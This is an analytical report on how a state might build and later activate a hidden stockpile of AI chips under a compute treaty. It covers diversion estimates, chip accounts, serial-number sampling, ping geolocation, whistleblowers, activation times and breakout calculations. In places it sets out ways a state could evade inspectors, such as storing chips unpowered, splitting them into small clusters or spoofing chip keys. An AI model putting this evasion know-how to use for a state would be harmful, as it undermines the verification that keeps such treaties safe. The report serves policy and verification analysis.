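No state is known to have built a hidden chip reserve, so estimates of how large one could be have to come from models. The AI Futures Project's supplement *Covert AI Projects* models a Chinese effort that starts one year before the 2029 deal in Plan A. It assumes that China runs the diversion well and that the United States carries out the policies the plan recommends. The estimate covers only the chips China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

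In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e of AI computing power at the beginning of 2029. The project estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of this stock, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, about 0.75 percent of the stock. These figures cover what China could acquire and don't account for the chance that someone later finds the chips.

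A gap like the one at Megaspeed, which might have an innocent explanation, would presumably not count as "unambiguous". The United States could therefore enter the treaty with strong suspicions and a list of missing chips but no proof.

Plan A's other figures are easier to reconcile once they are all in the same unit:

| Figure | Share of the world's stock | H100e, if the stock is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
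| Low end of the 80 percent interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Hidden chips assumed in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80 percent interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if governments trace 98.5 percent | 1.5% | 3 million |

The claim that governments could trace 98.5 percent of chips is therefore cautious, since it allows for a reserve twice the median estimate and slightly above the top of the interval. The scenario branch uses a reserve of 500,000 H100e, which is well within the interval but only a third of the median, so a reader who knew only the story would underestimate the reserve the project considers most likely.

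The 98.5 percent figure is also ambiguous, because Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten applies it first to all existing chips and later to China's. The difference is large, since ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power. If that share still held in 2029, China would have 25 million H100e, and 1.5 percent of that would be only 375,000. A reserve of 1.5 million would be 6 percent of China's chips, but the United States could miss all of it and still account for more than 99 percent of the world's stock.

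Past smuggling suggests the forecast may be low. Smugglers had probably brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and more than twice the top of the project's interval. Some of that trade was publicly known, with reported cases amounting to 282,000 H100e. But even if all of those chips arrived, some 380,000 more, nearly 2 percent of the world's stock, would have entered China without any public allegation. The forecast therefore depends on much better American enforcement than there was in 2024 and 2025. It also covers only one year of effort, while the smugglers had two.

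Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted smuggling effort in 2024 would exceed 12,500 chips. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times higher. The AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain about them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes a cruder estimate by counting the chips that can't be traced to an owner. It uses Epoch's ownership data, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. (They write of chips, but the unit is probably H100e, since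 the total matches the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk cites from Epoch.)

That bound could be too high or too low. A chip whose owner isn't publicly known hasn't necessarily been hidden, and governments with access to sales records could trace many more chips than the public can. But a chip with a known owner may not be where the owner says it is. Megaspeed's purchases were on record, yet 50,000 of the chips were missing from its sites.

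### Why the timing of diversion matters

A state could divert chips much more easily before a treaty's accounting begins than afterwards. Today a manufacturer may not know where its chips end up. Grunewald and Fist note that US law gives companies an incentive to do only minimal checking, and in 2025 they were still proposing a requirement to notify the government when controlled chips changed hands. Inspectors who arrived in 2029 would have to reconstruct years of sales from incomplete records, some of them held by the state they were investigating.

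New chips would be harder to hide, since inspectors would track them from the factory, as in the MIRI draft. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because production is so concentrated. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If these controls worked, the hidden stockpile could not grow after the treaty began.

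The last year before a treaty is especially valuable to a cheating state because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast. If the stock grew from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the start of 2029, it would more than double every year. More than half of the computing power in existence when the treaty began would then come from chips made in the previous twelve months. A state that started diverting chips two years ahead could draw on nearly four-fifths of the eventual stock, but many of its chips would be older and slower.

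Fast growth also makes the chips smuggled so far less important. If all 660,000 H100e were still working in 2029, they would be only a third of one percent of the world's stock, though still more than the reserve in the scenario branch.

Huawei stockpiled chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and high-bandwidth memory before US controls on them took effect, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Chinese customers also bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US controls, in the year before the US banned those too. These purchases were for business, not for a hidden reserve, but they show how much buyers can accumulate while the rules are still changing. Huawei's stockpile also suggests that a treaty register should cover components, because a state could store dies and memory separately and assemble them later.

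Smugglers can also respond quickly. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, they brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation. Epoch AI converts that figure to about 44,000 H100e. Treaty negotiations that lasted a year or more would give a government much longer to prepare, unless the parties began recording chip sales while still negotiating.

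These are reasons to count chips early rather than rely on finding them later. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in separate clusters of 5,000. With 5,000 chips per site, a reserve of 1.5 million H100s would fill 300 sites, and the same computing power in B200s would fill 120.

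## Whether inspectors can find chips that are switched off

AI chips use a great deal of electricity when they are running and turn nearly all of it into heat, and many proposals for catching a secret project rely on detecting the power use or the heat. Chips in storage use no power and give off no heat, so inspectors looking for a hidden stockpile would instead need evidence that somebody has the chips, such as sales records, serial numbers or a person who has seen the warehouse.

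### Signals that disappear when chips are off

Even a working cluster can be hard to detect from outside. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a small load would reveal a secret site. About 500 data centres around the world can draw more than 10 megawatts, and over 80 percent of data-centre electricity goes to computing other than AI. The computing power that new chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a site with the same computing power will need less electricity and be harder to notice. Liquid cooling might make a site easier to detect, but some H100s can be cooled with air alone.

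*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more hopeful about electricity. It suggests that even coarse data on a country's power grid could help expose undeclared data centres, although a government might refuse to share such data because its grid is strategically valuable. But this method only works if the chips are drawing power. If the 5,000 chips were in boxes, the warehouse would use little power beyond lighting and climate control, and the chips would produce no waste heat for infrared satellites to detect and no network traffic to intercept.

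Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone if fully built. Every layer includes some way of dealing with undeclared chips, but only some of these would help with chips in storage:

| Layer | How it deals with undeclared chips | Use against chips in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip refuses to do forbidden work | Does not find them, but could make them useless once switched on |
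| Network taps | Tamper-proof servers lock in a similar way | The same |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction | Could show that a chip is missing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Works if someone who knows comes forward |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or let something slip | Works if inspectors reach someone who knows |
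| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Works if people talk or write about the store |

The locks are appealing because they would act on chips nobody had found. But millions of chips already exist without adequate locks, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also report that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' hardware security. A state with a hidden stockpile could work on the locks for years with no inspector checking the chips for damage. For chips hidden before a treaty begins, inspectors would mostly have to rely on records and people.

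### How a chip account works

A chip account is bookkeeping for a whole country. Inspectors add up the chips that the country has made or imported, subtract those that it has exported or scrapped, and compare the result with the chips on the treaty's register:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

The figures for an imaginary country might look like this:

| Entry | Chips |
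|---|---|
| Made in the country | 4,000,000 |
| Imported | 6,000,000 |
| Exported | −600,000 |
| Scrapped, with proof | −400,000 |
| Declared and confirmed | −8,900,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The missing 100,000 chips could be a hidden stockpile, or factories and customs offices could have overcounted the original 10 million by 1 percent, in which case no chips are missing. An undercount would be worse for the inspectors, because if the records had missed 100,000 chips and the state had hidden the same number, the account would balance.

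Such errors do not necessarily average out in a large stock. Suppose each of the 10 million entries had an independent 1 percent chance of being a false record of a chip that never existed. The total would be too high by 100,000, give or take a few hundred. Inspectors who knew the error rate could correct for it almost exactly, but they would have to estimate it. If they could establish only that it was between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the number of missing chips would be uncertain across a range of 100,000. Baker and colleagues acknowledge more generally that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

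How much an accounting error matters depends on the size of the reserve. If China had 25 million H100e in 2029, a 1 percent error would be 250,000 H100e. That is enough to mask the low end of the AI Futures Project's forecast for the reserve, but the median forecast of 1.5 million is six times the error and should show up in a competent account.

Smuggled chips would show up as a gap only if inspectors' chip accounts covered the right countries. A chip smuggled through Malaysia to China may never appear among China's recorded imports, so China's account would still balance and the gap would be in Malaysia's. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' worldwide sales records and help from every country along the route.

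Harack and colleagues argue that because the supply of chips is finite, each chip inspectors confirm reduces the number that could be hidden. They add that secret factories would undermine this count, since their chips would never be included in it. But a country has limited money and engineers, and those it commits to known production are unavailable for a secret plant, so inspectors can at least roughly estimate how many chips could be missing from the count.

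### Tracing individual chips

Serial numbers would let inspectors move from an unexplained total to particular chips that an owner has to produce. They could not look at every chip often, because there are millions. A random sample can be surprisingly small, though. If 1 percent of the chips on a long list are missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^n

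For 300 chips, that is about 95 percent.

If inspectors sample chips from the state's own register, they test whether the declared chips exist, and a state with a hidden stockpile may have described those truthfully. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to sample serial numbers from the manufacturers' records and ask where each chip is now.

Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody in which inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with the help of video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. They suggest that inspectors could also trace many of the chips sold before the tracking began, but some buyers will have resold theirs or gone out of business.

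Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips with a registry, physical inspections and continuous monitoring at declared sites. Their plan focuses on not losing chips, because a lost chip would be very hard to find again. From a distance, AI servers look much like other computers, and they don't emit radiation as nuclear material does.

### Location checks that need a reply

Some chips could report their own location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team compared five ways to check the location of exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met the team's standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. In more than 10 million simulated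 scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

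A chip that is switched off sends no reply. If it had been replying until recently, inspectors would have reason to look for it. But Harack and colleagues caution that AI chips often need maintenance or fail, so a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering. If 3 percent of a million registered chips failed in a year, inspectors would have to examine 30,000 failed chips to be sure that no working chips had gone into storage.

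The method is even less useful for a chip that went into storage before anyone registered it, because inspectors would not know to ping it. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also have a different device reply in that chip's place. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips are not secure enough to withstand the most capable states, and expect sufficiently secure replacements to take at least two years to develop. Location checks would therefore do more to stop a state from moving declared chips into a reserve than to reveal a reserve it already had.

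### Searches and informants

Inspectors who suspect a particular site can demand to see it, which arms-control specialists call a challenge inspection. Switching chips off gives them no special protection in such an inspection. Under the MIRI draft, keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a declared facility is itself a violation, so inspectors who found a warehouse full of chips would not have to prove what the chips were for.

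MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens this rule by also requiring registration of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The change is meant to stop a state from training a model across many small sites, but it would also mean that a state needed 6,250 separate places to store 100,000 H100s in sets small enough to be exempt.

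Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker and colleagues treat site inspections and satellite images as supplements to their six layers because a state could hide or disguise a building. A plain warehouse needs little disguise because it already looks ordinary. The best hiding places may be military bases, where governments are least willing to admit foreigners.

The greatest threat to a hidden stockpile is probably the people who know about it, as it was for Iran's plant at Natanz and the Soviet weapons programme. Under the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, staff would regularly meet inspectors in person and could report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. These programmes work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. These counts may not include everyone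 who built or maintained the data centres.

A stockpile could do without nearly all of those people. It would need some officials, buyers and drivers at first, and later perhaps only guards. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a state could hide a training network, partly because technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites. That argument is much weaker for unused chips.

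Harack and colleagues are also less confident in informants when the stakes are high, because a state can choose loyal staff and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. Even an intelligence agency that knew about a stockpile might keep quiet to protect its source.

Inspectors may have their best chance of catching the state while it is still acquiring the chips. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion, and the spending would produce no visible computing or income. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their supplementary methods. The state could deceive auditors with forged accounts, but more people would then know the secret.

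### Signs that a state is ready to use its chips

Chips in a warehouse are easy to overlook partly because almost everything needed to run them is somewhere else. At 6 megawatts for every 5,000 chips, 100,000 H100s would need 120 megawatts to run, and 1.5 million would need 1.8 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but running a large reserve would still take a lot of power.

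A state that wanted to start its hidden chips quickly would prepare power and cooling in advance. It might build substations with far more capacity than their customers used, or put up halls with cooling but no computers. It would also need network switches and cables in storage, and engineers with recent experience of running large clusters. Inspectors could look for all of these while the chips were off.

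Some of the necessary methods already exist. Baker and colleagues note that data centres use many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents and public statements could help reveal a hidden site. They also suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities and visit them during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms. An empty hall with a 100-megawatt power connection and no plausible tenant would be a good candidate for a challenge inspection.

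The state therefore has to trade secrecy against speed. If it stockpiles only chips, inspectors have little to find, but it must set up power, cooling and networks after the treaty fails, which could take far longer than the training run. If it prepares the buildings too, it can start sooner but leaves more evidence and involves more people.

Conventional data centres make this trade-off less severe because they already have power, cooling and staff. A state could replace their computers with chips from storage, and could do the same at a declared AI site once the inspectors had left. Spare capacity can have innocent explanations, such as a factory that closed or a cloud company that expected more customers, so inspectors would need other evidence as well, such as a gap in the chip account, before they could make a serious accusation.

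### How much certainty a treaty needs

Time often helps inspectors, because the chance of finding a stockpile accumulates over the years. If they had a 10 percent chance each year, independent of earlier years, they would have a 65 percent chance over a decade. At 2 percent a year, the chance over a decade would be only 18 percent, and nobody knows which annual figure is closer to the truth. The annual chance might also fall once a state has finished buying and moving its chips, since inspectors would get fewer new leads. However, people who know about the stockpile may still defect, quarrel or grow careless.

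Harack and colleagues emphasise the opposite difficulty, which is that a state with no secret chips would struggle to prove it. A state can easily prove that it has something by showing it, but proving that it has nothing hidden would take an exhaustive search. Even if the state opened every building that inspectors asked to see, some doubt could remain.

Refusing access would not prove that a country is hiding chips either. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But according to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed he was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but it did not find the stockpiles it expected.

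Panda and McKeon, who have experience in nuclear policy, advise people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time for governments to act, and does not promise to notice every missing gram. A compute treaty would need similar standards for how many hidden chips would be dangerous and how quickly inspectors should find them.

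Harack and colleagues observe that no arms agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware and ask how worried other states should be about the remaining 20 percent. They answer that this depends on why the states made the agreement. Baker and colleagues list options that inspectors have short of declaring a violation: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of some clusters and partial penalties. An unexplained gap of 100,000 chips could justify the first few without proof that the chips were in a warehouse.

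Setting a significant quantity would be harder for chips than for uranium, because the number would keep changing. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a recording error that could hide enough chips for one project when the treaty began could, three years later, hide enough for 27 projects. Unless the treaty also slowed research, inspectors would have to keep tracing old chips to maintain the assurance they had at the start.

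## How long it takes to turn stored chips into a working cluster

How quickly a state could activate a hidden stockpile depends mainly on how much of the work it has done before the treaty ends. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took about four months to turn a disused factory into a working cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Developers who started from bare land have taken about 16 months to get clusters at least that large running. A state with its buildings ready might need only a month or two, while one with chips but no power supply could wait for years.

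### What has to happen before training starts

Much of the work has little to do with the chips themselves, and a state could finish part of it while the treaty was still in force:

| Step | What it involves | Could a state do it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A hall that can carry heavy racks | Yes |
| Power | A substation or generators, and backup supply | Yes |
| Cooling | Chillers or cooling towers, pumps and pipes | Yes |
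| Racks | Fixing servers in place and connecting them to power and cooling | Yes, if it keeps the chips in the hall |
| Network | Switches and many thousands of cables | Yes, if the racks are in place |
| Testing | Running the cluster under load to find faults | Once, but it would have to test again after storage |
| Repairs | Replacing chips, cables and power supplies that fail | It can only store spares |
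| Software | Drivers, scheduling and training code that can recover from failures | Mostly, with practice on other clusters |

Testing is hard to skip. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another, so one bad cable can slow or stop a run. Engineers find such faults by running the cluster at full load, which uses the power and gives off the heat that a hidden stockpile otherwise avoids.

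Chips cost more than the rest of a data centre but often take less time to obtain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power its computing equipment draws), with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utilities. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in July that processors have "relatively shorter lead times", so the company can wait to buy them until it is surer of demand (Microsoft, 2026).

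A stockpile gives a state its chips at the start of a project, whereas commercial developers can wait until late in construction to get theirs. Having the chips already would matter a great deal if nobody would sell the state any after the treaty ended. The state would still have to do the slow construction work unless it had done it in advance, which would have given inspectors more to find.

### How fast companies have built clusters

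The fastest well-documented project is Colossus, xAI's first cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk wrote that it took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, broadly supports Musk's figure. It dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September, 131 days later. xAI saved time by converting a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building.

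The company also says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. The full interval between the two milestones must have been longer, because xAI's own timeline puts the doubled cluster 276 days after groundbreaking, or 154 days after the first phase. Epoch AI dates them 168 days apart. By either count, the second 100,000 chips took longer than the first, even though the site was already running.

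Three later records, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, cover larger projects:

| Site | Starting point | First large cluster in use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Disused factory, April 2024 | 100,000 H100e, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Existing building, February 2025 | 278,000 H100e, October 2025 | 8 months |
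| Stargate Abilene, Texas, first building | Bare land, May 2024 | 127,000 H100e, September 2025 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana, first seven buildings | Bare land, February 2024 | 300,000 H100e, June 2025 | 16 months |

Some of these dates are estimates. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI assumed that the buildings were running because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. Amazon's cloud chief did not confirm until October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's own chips were in use there, so the actual time could be as long as 20 months.

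The Texas site took 16 months, even though Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked on it around the clock. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction to the opening of the first two buildings. Epoch AI thinks only one of the two was fully running by then and the other followed in December.

Larger clusters take even longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, and several of those were forecasts that proved optimistic. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026 but pushed the dates back in April, after an Oracle post implied that only 200 megawatts were running (Epoch AI, *Changelog*). The site probably passed a gigawatt around November.

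The time needed therefore depends as much on the size of the reserve as on its readiness. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for hidden Chinese chips is 1.5 million H100e, about the same as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now lists as the world's largest AI data centre at 1.475 million H100e. xAI took more than 15 months to bring the first 1.1 million H100e there into use. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A state with a reserve that large would have to spread it over many existing sites or build on a scale that few companies have managed. But it could start training on the first part of the reserve while it installed the rest.

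### From the first rack to the first training run

A state with a data hall ready would skip most of those months. According to Nvidia's announcement, carried by IT-Online, training on xAI's Colossus cluster began 19 days after the first rack arrived. This is probably the most relevant published figure for a stockpile, but training may have begun on a small part of the cluster. Epoch AI reports 25,000 chips in use on 11 August and the full 100,000 three weeks later.

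The companies involved also had reason to advertise their speed. Supermicro, which had helped build the cluster, sponsored the detailed tour of the building that Kennedy describes in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*.

Other evidence suggests that a few months is more typical. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI judges that three months was enough to install about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in the first building. Epoch AI generally assumes that a chip enters use one quarter after it is sold. It estimates that a building will open 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time for interior work, racks and the network, or later if power or cooling is late. For one Texas site, it allows six months after a building is complete. Epoch AI has watched many sites, but these are working assumptions that cannot be checked against a full set of delivery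 records.

Practice seems to make installation much faster. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that it had cut its "dock-to-live" time, from the delivery of new AI chips to their first use, by nearly half in its largest regions within a year. It did not give the number of days. Microsoft had installed chips at dozens of sites by then, whereas the team in charge of a secret reserve might be building its first large cluster.

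### Chips that wait for power

Even the richest companies have had chips before they had anywhere to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power and that he lacked "warm shells to plug into", as TechRadar reported. A warm shell is an empty data centre that already has power, water and other infrastructure.

Nadella said that a company that cannot build fast enough near a power supply "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", according to the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. He called this "my problem today", so Microsoft was facing the constraint, but the remark does not show how many chips were idle. TechRadar read him more definitely, as saying that Microsoft already had chips it could not plug in. Hood had described the same constraint in October 2025, saying that Microsoft had been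 short of space or power, not processors, for years, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

By July 2026 Microsoft was adding a gigawatt of capacity in a single quarter, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, where the company houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents, is the clearest recent case of halls waiting for power. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* found that 12 of these tents looked complete at the end of August 2026 but were not connected to the gas plants meant to power them. Epoch AI expected six to start by the end of November. The other six depend on a plant due in 2028, so they could stand unused for nearly two years.

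xAI got around part of this problem at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. A government in a hurry would have more options, since it could waive permits or take electricity from other users. How much it would need depends on the reserve. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus drew about 139 megawatts of IT power, and cooling and other overheads usually add 20 to 40 percent. Many countries could supply that much. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects China and the United States to find it easiest to power AI on a very large scale, but thinks other countries could still run a few gigawatt sites.

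A state with underused data centres would be in a better position than Microsoft was, because it would already have warm shells.

### Three levels of readiness

These records support rough estimates for a reserve of about 100,000 H100e:

| Condition of the reserve | Work still to do | Activation time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a warehouse, with no site prepared | Everything | 4 to 18 months, or over 2 years without a power supply | Commercial projects |
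| Chips beside a finished but empty hall with power and cooling | Racks, network, testing | 1 to 6 months | Commercial projects and Epoch AI's assumptions |
| Chips installed and tested, then switched off | Restarting, retesting, repairs, software | A few days to 2 months | Inference only |

The low end of the first range is possible only if the state has a large building it can convert quickly, as xAI did. In the second case, a month would be fast but plausible for a well-rehearsed team, given the 19 days at Colossus. The work could take six months if the hall turned out to be less finished than its owner believed.

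The estimate for installed chips is the least certain, because no well-known AI cluster has stood idle for years and then started again. Data centres often restart servers after maintenance, which suggests that a cluster in good condition could be running again within days. After several years, though, engineers would have to check the cooling system for leaks and corrosion, retest the network and replace whatever had failed. That might take two months, but this figure is a guess.

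All three ranges could be too short because they are based on commercial projects. xAI worked openly with Nvidia, used new chips of one type, and had the manufacturer's engineers available to help. A secret reserve might contain several models from different dealers, some without the matching servers or network equipment. Few people would know about it, so few could plan its installation, and foreign suppliers might refuse to help once the treaty had collapsed. The famous commercial projects are also unusually fast. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, mostly at large American sites, and smaller projects that ran late attract less attention.

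On the other hand, a state that hid chips could spend years preparing to install them, while companies do not usually buy chips that far ahead. Before the treaty ended, the state could design the layout, train its engineers at declared sites and cut every cable to length. It might also accept costs and safety risks that a company would not. Commercial records cannot show which of these differences would matter more, and the effect would depend on whether the state had planned for a quick start or had merely hidden some chips.

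### How chips age in storage

A chip has no moving parts and suffers little wear while switched off. Electronics-industry storage standards deal largely with moisture, because damp inside a chip's packaging can turn to steam and crack the packaging when a factory solders the chip to a board. This risk matters less for a stockpile of complete servers than for one of loose chips, because the chips in servers are already soldered. Servers stored in dry, stable conditions could plausibly last for years, although corrosion, batteries, fans, and the seals in liquid-cooling systems could cause trouble.

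Even a low failure rate would create a lot of work. Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 stored chips failed to start, at random, in servers that each hold eight. The chance that all eight chips in a server worked would be

0.98^8 ≈ 85 percent

About 1,900 of the 12,500 servers would then have at least one dead chip. Engineers could leave those servers out or combine working parts from several of them, but both would take time. If the manufacturer had stopped making the model, the state would have to rely on spares it had stored years earlier.

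The state could keep copies of all the software that worked when it stored the chips, so the old software would still run. But the manufacturer might no longer adapt newer training methods to old chips. The state's own engineers would then have to do that, and some of those who knew the hardware best might have left.

If current trends continue, the reserve would lose its advantage over rivals long before it stopped working. Epoch AI studied 500 AI supercomputers and found that performance per chip and the number of chips per system had each grown 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Together, these trends increase the computing performance of a leading cluster about 2.6-fold each year.

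Suppose that a state stores 100,000 chips that together match the world's leading cluster. After three years at that rate, each new chip would do the work of about four stored ones, so a rival could match the whole reserve with 24,000 new chips. The leading cluster would also contain many more chips. A treaty that froze chip designs would remove the first effect, and one that also stopped clusters from growing would remove both:

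| Years in storage | Reserve as a share of the leading cluster, on current trends | If chip designs stop improving | If clusters also stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The last column assumes that every stored chip still works. It also shows a drawback of a strict treaty, since holding back everyone's declared hardware keeps an old hidden reserve competitive.

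The table compares the reserve only with other clusters. The stored chips would be as fast as when they went into storage, and better algorithms would make them more useful. But they would need much more electricity than newer chips to do the same work. If energy efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, chips three years newer could match the 139-megawatt Colossus cluster with about 34 megawatts, which would be far easier to supply at short notice.

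A freeze could make the reserve easier or harder to maintain. If factories kept making the same models for permitted uses, spare parts and experienced engineers would remain available. If the treaty closed the factories, the state would have to repair its hidden chips with parts from other hidden chips, and the reserve would shrink a little with each repair.

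## How much time a stockpile saves

The time a hidden stockpile saves depends on what other chips the state has or can get. On the assumptions below, 500,000 hidden H100e would save about half a day for a state that still had 5 million declared H100e. If the state had lost its declared chips and depended on its factories for new ones, the same stockpile could save more than four months. It could also save nothing if it took too long to activate.

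The inputs are illustrative. They are round numbers, chosen to be roughly in line with current estimates for China:

| Input | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one H100e | 10^15 FLOP per second | Peak speed at 16-bit precision, rounded |
| Utilisation | 40% | Assumption |
| Hidden reserve | 500,000 H100e | One branch of the Plan A scenario |
| Declared chips | 5 million H100e | Rough estimate of China's stock in 2026 |
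| New production | 50,000 H100e a month | Slightly below one estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 |
| Activation time | 0 or 120 days | Best case, and about the time xAI took to convert a factory |
| Size of the run | 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP | Recent and expected frontier models |

### From FLOP to days

The running time is the FLOP needed divided by chips × speed × utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100e performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so 500,000 of them perform about 1.7 × 10^25 a day. They would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 6 days and one of 10^27 in about 58.

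| Chips in use (H100e) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 500,000 | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 1.5 million | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 5 million | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

These estimates are 2.5 times as long as they would be under the MIRI draft's assumptions of 50 percent utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic. The shortest are still unrealistically short. Each training step depends on the one before, so beyond some point adding chips does little to speed up training. Utilisation also tends to fall as clusters grow.

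If a state had only its reserve and took 120 days to activate the chips, its breakout time would be 126 days for the smaller run and 178 days for the larger. Activation would take up nearly all of the time for the smaller run.

### How large frontier runs are now

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 4 December). These include some that were the most capable models available at the time.

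Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now suggests that rules for large developers should apply from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported. A training run of that size would take 14 hours on 500,000 H100e.

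The disclosure started an argument about compute treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on monitoring computation. Plan A would publish new algorithms, assuming that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That monitoring is harder if smaller clusters are enough.

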